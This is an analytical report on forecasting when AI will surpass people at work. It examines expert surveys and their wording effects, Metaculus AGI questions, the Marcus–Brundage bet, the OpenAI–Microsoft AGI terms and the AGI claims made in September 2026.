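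The argument draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms don't grow without limit. A firm can do a job itself or buy it from another business. Doing the job in-house gets harder as the firm grows, because managers have more people to direct and more departments to keep informed. Beyond some size, buying is cheaper. If AI agents could coordinate well enough, this limit might disappear, and firms could become far larger than any today.

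A small improvement in coordination could have a large effect. Suppose a job passes through 20 handovers between agents, and one garbled handover ruins it. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per handover, the job succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. A firm could then trust the agents with a job it couldn't have given them before, even though they are no better at their individual tasks.

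Both sides agree that a model's scores on separate tasks don't show when the economy will change. If either is right, S(t) could pass 0.5 without much visible effect. If Imas and colleagues are right, the economy could then change dramatically while S(t) hardly moved, because the formula counts tasks one at a time and leaves out how well agents combine them.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Imas and colleagues about what would start the change. Narayanan and Kapoor see better coordination as one more ability that companies have to turn into products and reorganise around, while Imas and colleagues think enough of it would change which kinds of firm can survive. The two views may be more compatible than they seem, since the level of coordination could determine what the economy eventually looks like, while adaptation determines how long it takes to get there.

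The threshold argument also risks being circular. Imas explains that he and his co-authors define their thresholds by how they transform the economy. If agents became much better at working together but the economy stayed the same, a defender could say that the agents hadn't yet reached the threshold. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure coordination separately and name the critical level in advance.

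They could then compare firms. If the coordination argument is right, firms that get better-coordinated agents should change sharply once the agents pass that level, even if they had reorganised very little beforehand. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms with the same agents should get very different results, depending on how long they have spent reorganising. New firms would be especially useful to study because they have no old departments to rearrange. If they quickly outgrew established competitors, the decades that factories needed would look like a poor guide to how quickly AI will change business.

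Imas also predicts that AI will affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. Testing this would be useful but wouldn't settle the dispute, since wages could also move first under gradual adaptation. The firm surveys can't settle it either. The Census Bureau asks whether a business uses AI, and McKinsey asks how widely, but neither measures how well a firm's agents work together.

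## Expert surveys and how wording moves the date

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work better and more cheaply than people. AI supremacy requires machines to outperform people only at most business work, so a researcher with consistent views should expect it no later than the date they give in these surveys. But the date depends heavily on the wording. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation.

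### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites people to its surveys if they published in the previous year at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2022 it used two conferences, and 738 people took part. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and one journal, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid participants, so that the survey wouldn't attract only people with strong opinions. They also tested the questions by asking people to explain aloud how they understood them.

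The response rate was only 15%, so the results may be biased, though one known bias probably makes the forecast too late. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and Grace and colleagues found that they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A bigger limitation, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting.

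Each participant answers in one of two formats, chosen at random. In the fixed-probability format, people say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year format, they give the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the fixed-probability group put the 50% date 17 years away, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

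To combine the formats, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers. If Fⱼ(t) is the chance that person j gives to HLMI arriving within t years, the combined forecast for n people is the average of their curves:

F(t) = (1/n) Σⱼ Fⱼ(t)

The 50% date is the first year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

The curves are gamma distributions. Each is determined by two numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that one researcher had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When he used curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

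The averaging matters more. Suppose five researchers give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 97% for a certain year. The average is 39%, far from any of their answers, and the median is 5%. Adamczewski found a similar split in the answers about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group's curves were close to zero and another's were close to 100%. The date of 2116 is therefore roughly when the average of two opposed groups reaches 50%, and few researchers may themselves put the chance near 50% for that year.

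### The dates from 2016 to 2024

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50% in each survey.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation of labour) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally put HLMI 37 years away, in 2059. Later changes to the code and data cleaning moved the date to 2060.

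The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then fell by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts had also added four publication venues to the original two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The questions were worded almost identically, so most of the drop was probably a real change in researchers' opinions.

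The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. It did not publish the results until September 2026, so the answers predate every model released in 2025 and 2026, and 2042 may be well out of date as a summary of researchers' views. The organisers also believe the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for participants.

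### Why the two dates should be close together

In all four surveys, the combined forecast put full automation more than 50 years later than HLMI. But HLMI should make full automation possible immediately or soon afterwards, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task in accountancy better and more cheaply than an accountant, it is hard to see which part of the occupation they couldn't do. If a whole occupation also counts as one complicated task, full automation can't come later than HLMI.

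Curve fitting and averaging didn't create this gap, because it appears in the raw answers too. Adamczewski gives the median answers from 2023:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

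The two formats can't explain the gap either, because researchers gave much later dates for occupations in both. AI Impacts also assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that one group was simply more pessimistic. Something about the questions must have caused the gap.

One candidate is an instruction that came only with the question about tasks, to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Researchers who expect a war or an economic collapse might give a later date if they don't have to rule it out. But the disruption would have to be almost certain. Suppose full automation really is the same event as HLMI, and a disruption would always prevent it. The chance of full automation within 20 years would then be the chance of HLMI without disruption multiplied by the chance of no disruption:

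2% = 30% × (chance of no disruption)

A typical researcher would have to expect about a 93% chance of major disruption within 20 years. That is very hard to believe, since these researchers were still planning their next conference papers.

Another possibility is that researchers thought of "tasks" as mental work and "occupations" as including physical work. Grace and colleagues suggested this in their preprint, on the basis of their experience with testing the questions. Robots may well take longer to match a plumber than software takes to match a clerk. However, participants who got the question about occupations also named one that they thought would be among the last that machines could do. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare came third with 56 and management fourth with 49. If physical work were the main reason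 for the late date, more people should have named building trades. (They may also have flattered their own profession.)

The researchers surveyed may also have confused what machines could do with what firms would let them do. Both questions told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but "full automation of labour" suggests a change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake when they described the date of 2116 as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out. If the respondents did too, some of the gap would reflect how slowly they expected AI to spread through firms, and the later date would be closer to a forecast of D(t), the share of work that AI has actually taken over and does better.

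The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an especially difficult occupation they had named themselves. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace judges for 80 years can hardly say that machines will be able to do every job in 40. People who were asked about "every task" weren't first reminded of the hardest case.

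Researchers may also imagine a task as something small and well specified, such as writing a function or reading a scan. A job also includes deciding which tasks need doing, noticing when a request makes no sense and dealing with problems. The definition of HLMI counts these as tasks too, but someone answering a long survey could easily overlook them, just as the tests of paid work in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave most of them out.

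The last two explanations seem the most plausible, since neither requires researchers to hold bizarre beliefs or disregard an explicit instruction, but there is still little evidence for them. In their paper, Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They consider it a framing effect insofar as both questions describe the same event, but accept that participants may see the events as less closely connected. According to Portfolio, the organisers still couldn't explain the gap in the 2024 results. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would help explain it, especially if those who gave two different dates had to say what would happen in between.

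Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years in the combined forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. But the estimate is for areas of research, and matching people at computer vision doesn't by itself automate a job.

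Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He argues that one headline number will spread whatever the researchers do, and that without a pooled date, readers pick the one they like. He found seven articles that quoted either date; six gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. He is right about the selective quoting, but 2073 is a compromise between answers to two different questions and doesn't refer to any specific event.

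### What happened to the narrower milestones

The surveys also cover specific tasks. These forecasts should be a better test of researchers' foresight because some of the dates have passed. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers forecast that AI would translate as well as an amateur by 2024 and write good high-school essays by 2026. Neither forecast looks unreasonable, but it is hard to say exactly when AI reached either milestone.

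The translation milestone compares AI with someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, across most kinds of text and most popular languages. Microsoft's 2018 system beat the competition's error-ridden human translations of Chinese news, so it may have met the milestone six years early for that language pair and kind of text. By 2024, the best systems outscored the human translations in all three language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined. This is good evidence that AI had reached amateur level in those languages. It is weak evidence about Arabic contracts or Czech poetry, and none of the studies compared AI with a fluent amateur.

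The essay task required AI to write a history essay that would get high grades and pass a plagiarism detector. Chatbots have been writing presentable school essays since at least 2023, so the forecast was probably a few years too late. But a strict teacher might give the same essay a much lower mark than a generous one. The meaning of the plagiarism condition has also changed. Traditional detectors look for copied sentences, but schools now want to know whether a machine wrote the essay, so an original essay by a chatbot could pass the detector named in the question and still get the pupil into trouble.

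Go is much easier to score. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol before the first survey, so AI Impacts asked when a program would beat the best players after training on no more games than those players had played. In the question, AI Impacts estimated that Lee had played about 50,000. AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million, 100 times as many, so it clearly didn't qualify. Someone who remembered the milestone only as "beat humans at Go" would have counted it as achieved before anyone made the forecast.

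The milestone for the video game StarCraft is similar, because the program has to play from video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but it received data about the units directly from the game, so it didn't meet that condition.

Several other milestones are harder to settle:

| Milestone | What can be checked | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
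| Win the World Series of Poker | Results over thousands of hands | Whether AI has to enter the tournament, where luck plays a large part |
| Fine-tune an open language model without help | Whether the new model scores higher on a chosen test | How large the improvement must be |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | Whether test payments go through | Whether it must be secure enough for real customers |
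| Write a song that passes for a new one by a hit artist | How often listeners in a blind test are fooled | Whether the listeners are casual or devoted fans |
| Prove a theorem that a top mathematics journal would publish | Whether a journal accepts it | How much help people may give, and which date counts if review takes years |

In 2023, researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model on its own. Both forecasts now look cautious, since leading models can complete many software tasks that take people hours. The researchers expected AI to be able to prove publishable theorems 22 years after the survey.

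Grace and colleagues kept all the tasks from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. Of the 18 tasks they compared across the surveys, 15 had later predicted dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Some of this shift may be an artefact of the question format rather than a sign of growing pessimism. Respondents give a number of years from now, so the earliest possible answer is the date of the survey. If most researchers think AI has already passed a milestone and a few disagree, some of the probability in the average curve still falls in the future.

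The clearest milestones specify the opponent, the conditions and a countable result, but they are also the least like ordinary business. A milestone such as writing a good essay is closer to office work, where someone has to decide what is good enough, and establishing AI supremacy would require thousands of such decisions.

### The 90% threshold and the expert panel

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers using their easier threshold of 90% of tasks. They sent the survey to about 2,650 authors from two leading conferences, and 524 took part. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AI reaching that threshold by 2060.

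That is only one year earlier than AI Impacts' date from 2016 and the same as its date from 2022. If researchers took the percentages seriously, they expected AI to master the last and hardest tenth of tasks almost as soon as the rest. It seems more likely that many of them pictured something like "AI as good as people" and gave a date for that, without thinking much about whether the threshold was 90% or 100%. This is only a guess, because the surveys asked different people in different years.

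The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. Its definition of AGI excludes occupations that are mainly physical, but requires AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every other occupation. A system that beat nine accountants in ten but only eight lawyers in ten would not count as AGI.

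The panel's median date was 2050. The median among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same expert would not reach 50% until after 2050. Dropping the condition makes the panel look more optimistic than it is and makes the date seem comparable with AI Impacts' 2042, which has no such condition.

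| Survey | Threshold | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | About 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, above the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |

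Harder thresholds don't reliably have later dates in this table. The experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 were asked about the easiest threshold, but their range of dates includes 2042, the date AI Impacts got in 2024 for the threshold covering every task. Changes in the technology and in who was surveyed could easily hide the effect of the definition.

The answer to the institute's question also depends on agreement among the panellists, because AGI counts as having arrived when most of them say it has. This avoids the need to test every occupation, but panellists have to predict each other's opinions as well as the technology. If AI met the definition in 2045 and most of the panel refused to accept it until 2052, the correct forecast would be 2052. A panel that was easily impressed by a new model could also declare that AGI had arrived before AI met the definition.

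An earlier question shows how easily such answers can be misread. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say that progress by 2030 had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected. A panellist who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to wrongly judge it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

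### How much of the spread comes from wording

Because AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, the effect of wording is fairly easy to see. The median researcher asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median researcher asked about full automation gave it a 50% chance within 70 years, a wait 3.5 times as long. Asking how likely HLMI was by a given year, instead of when it would reach a given probability, doubled the expected wait from 17 years to 34. If the two effects multiply, a survey designer could make the expected wait seven times as long by changing only the wording and format.

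Researchers who answered the same question also disagreed widely. In the middle 70% of answers, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years, about a sevenfold difference. For full automation, it ranged from 20 to 200 years, a tenfold difference. By this crude comparison, wording and disagreement affect the forecasts about equally.

Wording explains nearly all of the gap between the headline dates of 2047 and 2116, because chance differences between such large groups of respondents would be small. It can't explain why one researcher expects HLMI in 7 years and another, reading the same question, expects it in 50. It also can't explain most of the fall from 2060 to 2047, since the question stayed the same.

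Some of the disagreement may still be about wording, because two people can read "every task" differently without realising it. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said "Not much". The forecasts varied so widely that many of these researchers must have been wrong about what their colleagues thought or meant.

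The same problem appears in a small poll from October 2026 that used a looser definition. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The sample is too small and too loosely selected to show much about the profession. But the first group were judging today's systems rather than forecasting, so they must disagree with the others about how good those systems are or what the definition requires.

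## Forecasting questions, bets and declarations that the threshold is reached

Someone eventually has to decide the outcome of a forecasting question or a bet, so whoever writes it must state in advance what would count as reaching the threshold and who will judge. Surveys don't require this, because nobody has to decide afterwards which researchers were right. The existing questions and bets are about AGI and HLMI, but one about AI supremacy would require the same choices.

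The best-known questions are on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines the answers into one community forecast. The question stays open until an AI system meets the resolution criteria. The site then sets the official date and scores the forecasts.

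Metaculus' question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* counts a system if someone demonstrates that it meets the criteria or its developers credibly state that it can. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. The official date is the first day anyone publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be long before the vote. If the three voters decided in 2028 that a model first publicly described in 2026 had met the criteria, the answer would be 2026.

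Accepting the developers' word makes a demonstration unnecessary, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable answer. The vote is meant to correct for this, but it can do so only if somebody objects.

### "Weakly general AI"

Metaculus originally called this event AGI. It now has a more modest name, in Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system has to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily manage:

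- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

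In the Loebner Prize contest, judges exchanged typed messages with people and programs to try to tell them apart. No program ever won the silver award, and the contest last ran in 2019. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a similar test in 2025. In five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The voters might accept this result as equivalent, or they might want longer conversations. AI companies have little reason to settle the matter, since they normally train their models to identify themselves as AI.

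AI has clearly met the Winograd criterion, which involves puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The van couldn't enter the tunnel because it was too tall", "it" means the van, but if "tall" becomes "low", "it" means the tunnel. The puzzles' inventors thought that solving them would take common sense. But language models scored above 90% on Winogrande, a large set of such puzzles, in the early 2020s, when they still made elementary mistakes about everyday life.

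The exam criterion is odder because it limits how many SAT exams a model's training data may include. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the required percentile, so the ability is no longer in doubt. But leading models are trained on much of the public internet, which holds far more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish a full list of their sources. On a strict reading, a model that gets every answer right might still fail because of its training data.

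The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was hard for early learning programs because the player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. In 2018 an OpenAI program found all 24 rooms, but it needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of practice and could do nothing else. Today's general models learn unfamiliar games much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). However, unlike Atari games, those environments wait for the player's next move.

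The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress during the game. This rule excludes four specialist programs joined together, and would also exclude many collections of business software that might reach AI supremacy.

None of the four criteria involves paid work. A model could meet them all without being able to prepare a tax return, and a model that could do an accountant's whole job might still fail at the game.

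### The "first general AI system"

A second Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets a harder test. The abilities it requires only have to be within reach of "at least some humans". The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions.

The system must meet three more criteria. It must average 90% on MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice exams, with at least 75% in every subject. It must solve 90% of a set of programming problems like those employers use in job interviews, and only its first attempt at each counts. Finally, given suitable robotic hands and the printed instructions, it must build a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or do something equivalent.

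Leading models have already averaged 90% on MMLU, but the requirement to score at least 75% in every subject is unreliable where the answer key is wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked part of the benchmark in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A model that knows virology well may therefore fail, while one that has memorised the key would pass.

Assembling the car is the only physical criterion, and probably the hardest. No firm needs an AI to do this, but many need one that can read a plan, handle small parts and notice when a piece doesn't fit. Because of this criterion, an AI could outperform people at every desk job and still not count as the first general AI system.

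Some people still think the criteria are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a play-money market on whether the system that meets them will be a real AGI. It gave a 76% chance that the criteria were too weak, but only seven people had traded, so the figure means little. The market's creator will settle it according to whether he or she feels comfortable calling the system AGI, so a question about a detailed test will be decided by one person's opinion.

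### How the dates moved later

The table shows the community's median date for each question at different times. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
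| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

In August 2025, forecasters expected weakly general AI in about 20 months. Eleven months later, they expected it in 25 months, although the models had improved greatly in between. The forecast date for the first general AI system became more than three years later during 2025, then moved eight months earlier.

A later date doesn't have to mean that forecasters have lost confidence in AI. In August 2025, the forecasts on Metaculus gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Every month without the event rules out some of the early dates, so the remaining dates have to share the whole 100%. Let F(t) be the original chance of arrival by date t. If the event still hasn't happened by date s, the new median m is the date at which:

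F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that F rises in a straight line from each of those three dates to the next. By 26 July 2026, F(s) is about 0.36, so the new median is where the old curve reaches 0.68, which is in July 2029. Someone who had learned nothing since August 2025 except that the question was still open should have made their forecast 27 months later. The actual forecast became only 16 months later. On this rough calculation, forecasters had become more optimistic about AI even though their date got later. The straight lines are a crude assumption, and some of the forecasters were probably different people by then.

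The forecast date also depends partly on how much anyone cares about running the test. Someone who believes that today's models have all four abilities may still answer 2028, because somebody has to organise a long Turing test, connect a model to an Atari game and persuade the voters.

Other evidence suggests that progress was faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. He finds that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months generally took between six and 18 months. Todd says he underestimated progress too.

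Wording matters on Metaculus as much as it does in surveys. The Metaculus question *In what year will there will be High Level Machine Intelligence* limits the AI Impacts definition of HLMI to cognitive tasks. In July 2026 the Metaculus estimate was 11 April 2028, about 14 years before the AI Impacts date of 2042.

That is also four months before the date for weakly general AI, which makes little sense, because a machine that beats people at every cognitive task should have no trouble with school mathematics and an old video game. Different groups may have answered the two questions, or forecasters may expect the ability to arrive before anyone completes the formal requirements of the easier test. Either way, a reader who sees "April 2028" shouldn't assume that the forecasters have thought hard about every cognitive task in the economy.

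### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on a checklist of ten tasks. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent sceptic about generative AI. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress.

| Expected level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
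| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Even an AI that could do the six easier ones would need to do two of the hardest four, so the bet requires some abilities that almost no human has. That is a strange bar for business purposes, because a publisher could replace most of its staff writers with a program that couldn't write anything close to Pulitzer quality.

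If Miles Brundage loses his bet with Gary Marcus, he donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he donates $2,000 to one of Brundage's. At those odds, Brundage needs a 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even. The forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in January 2025, though there were only 54 of them. But both men have promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charity.

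The two men tried to avoid some of the problems with the Metaculus questions. A panel of judges, whom both must accept, can take months and consult anyone they like. The judges may count a task as done if it is technically feasible at a reasonable cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has done it. Developers can adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems.

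One reader soon complained that Marcus and Brundage had no rule about repeatability, so a single brief without invented cases might count even if the next ten were full of them. Another pointed out that 10,000 lines of code could be a simple website or part of an operating system, and that one line in some programming languages can do as much as hundreds in others. A third suggested a different kind of task, running an IT department for a month without human help. This is much closer to a business application than anything on the list, but would take far longer to judge.

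The mathematics task was made stricter after experts raised concerns. An AI now has to convert all 20 proofs, using only theorems that are already in computer-readable libraries or close to them. For a 50% chance of a perfect score, it would need to succeed on about 97% of such proofs.

The judges have not ruled, and the deadline is more than a year away. Before Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if it scored even five out of ten. He accuses enthusiasts of assuming that a system brilliant at one kind of thinking will soon be brilliant at every kind. He argues that mathematics and programming are special because a computer can check the answers and generate endless practice material. It can't do that for a military strategy, or presumably for a marketing plan.

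This is a good reason not to extrapolate from proofs to paid work, though Marcus has a stake in the outcome. His evidence on the mathematics task may also be out of date already. He quotes Ernest Davis, who originally framed the task, as saying that automatic conversion of proofs did not seem close to being solved. By September, according to AGI Society, OpenAI had reported that Astra converted and checked a proposed proof of a famous problem in fluid flow. Outside mathematicians still had to examine the proof, and one success is far short of 20 out of 20.

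### Precise rules and broad ones

A developer can meet precise criteria without building what the person who wrote them had in mind. The 2018 program found every room in Montezuma's Revenge but was no closer to general intelligence. The risk grows once a test is famous, because companies can train their models on similar material and then advertise the score.

Broad criteria are harder to exploit, but they leave most of the decision to the judge. A panel of screenwriters would interpret "Oscar-calibre" differently from a panel of accountants, and even Oscar voters disagree about which scripts deserve the prize. If Marcus and Brundage had appointed the judges before publishing the bet, forecasters would at least have known whose taste they were predicting.

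A blind test can make a broad criterion more precise. One reader suggested giving people unfamiliar screenplays, some by AI and some by award-winning writers, and asking them to pick out the ones by AI. This is easy to score, but it measures whether people can recognise AI writing, so a dull AI screenplay could pass if it seemed to be written by a person.

Some forecasters don't define the threshold they predict. The 2026 edition of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* made nine predictions for the following year, the last of which was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it comes with no definition. Benaich does mark his own predictions. Of the ten he made a year earlier, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he required a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But it is hard to see how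 he could mark "AGI 2027" without first choosing a definition, and by then he will know what the models can do.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft agreements

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in return for access to OpenAI's technology, and that access would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to receive.

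Profit is a poor measure of what a system can do, although it is far easier to check than intelligence. If a billion people used a chatbot and OpenAI made a profit of $10 a month on each of them, it would reach $100 billion in ten months, even if the chatbot were worse than a competent professional at everything. And if five companies each had an AI that outperformed people at most work, competition might drive prices down so far that none of them ever made $100 billion.

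The word "capable" was also open to argument. If the test depended on what the systems could earn, someone would have to estimate their future profits, and the two companies would have wanted different estimates.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, with or without AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

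The panel settled who should judge whether AGI had been reached, which most definitions leave open, and it stopped OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights just by announcing AGI. But the companies didn't publish a definition for the panel to apply. OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so each would have had reason to argue for a definition that suited it. The fixed dates probably did more to prevent a quarrel, because if a right expires in 2030 anyway, a dispute about AGI affects only the years before then.

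AGI still mattered to the companies' contracts in March 2026, according to Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and suggested they might one day look back on this as the time when AGI was created. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society, which is linked to a scientific conference and journal on the subject, noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

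Both had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that Brockman had told an interviewer he was "70 to 80% there". He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. Without a test, nobody can say whether Astra closed the remaining gap or Brockman lowered his standard.

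Huang had already made one such declaration in March, when the interviewer Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied that it already could, because Fridman had said "a billion" and had not said "forever". He had in mind an app that becomes popular briefly and then fades. He also put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building NVIDIA at zero.

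That definition is at least about business, but it requires only one success. If a thousand AI agents each launched an app and only one succeeded, AI would meet Huang's standard despite a 99.9% failure rate. Few employers would say such a system outperformed their staff. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his interest in selling chips. Brockman also had an interest, because he was launching a product.

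A week after the release, AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a test in which a robot has to earn a degree as a student. Many of these tests had never been run on Astra. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

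OpenAI's own figures for Astra were strongest in mathematics and weaker on tests that resemble office work:

| Test | Astra's score, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench (automating workflows) | 41.4% |

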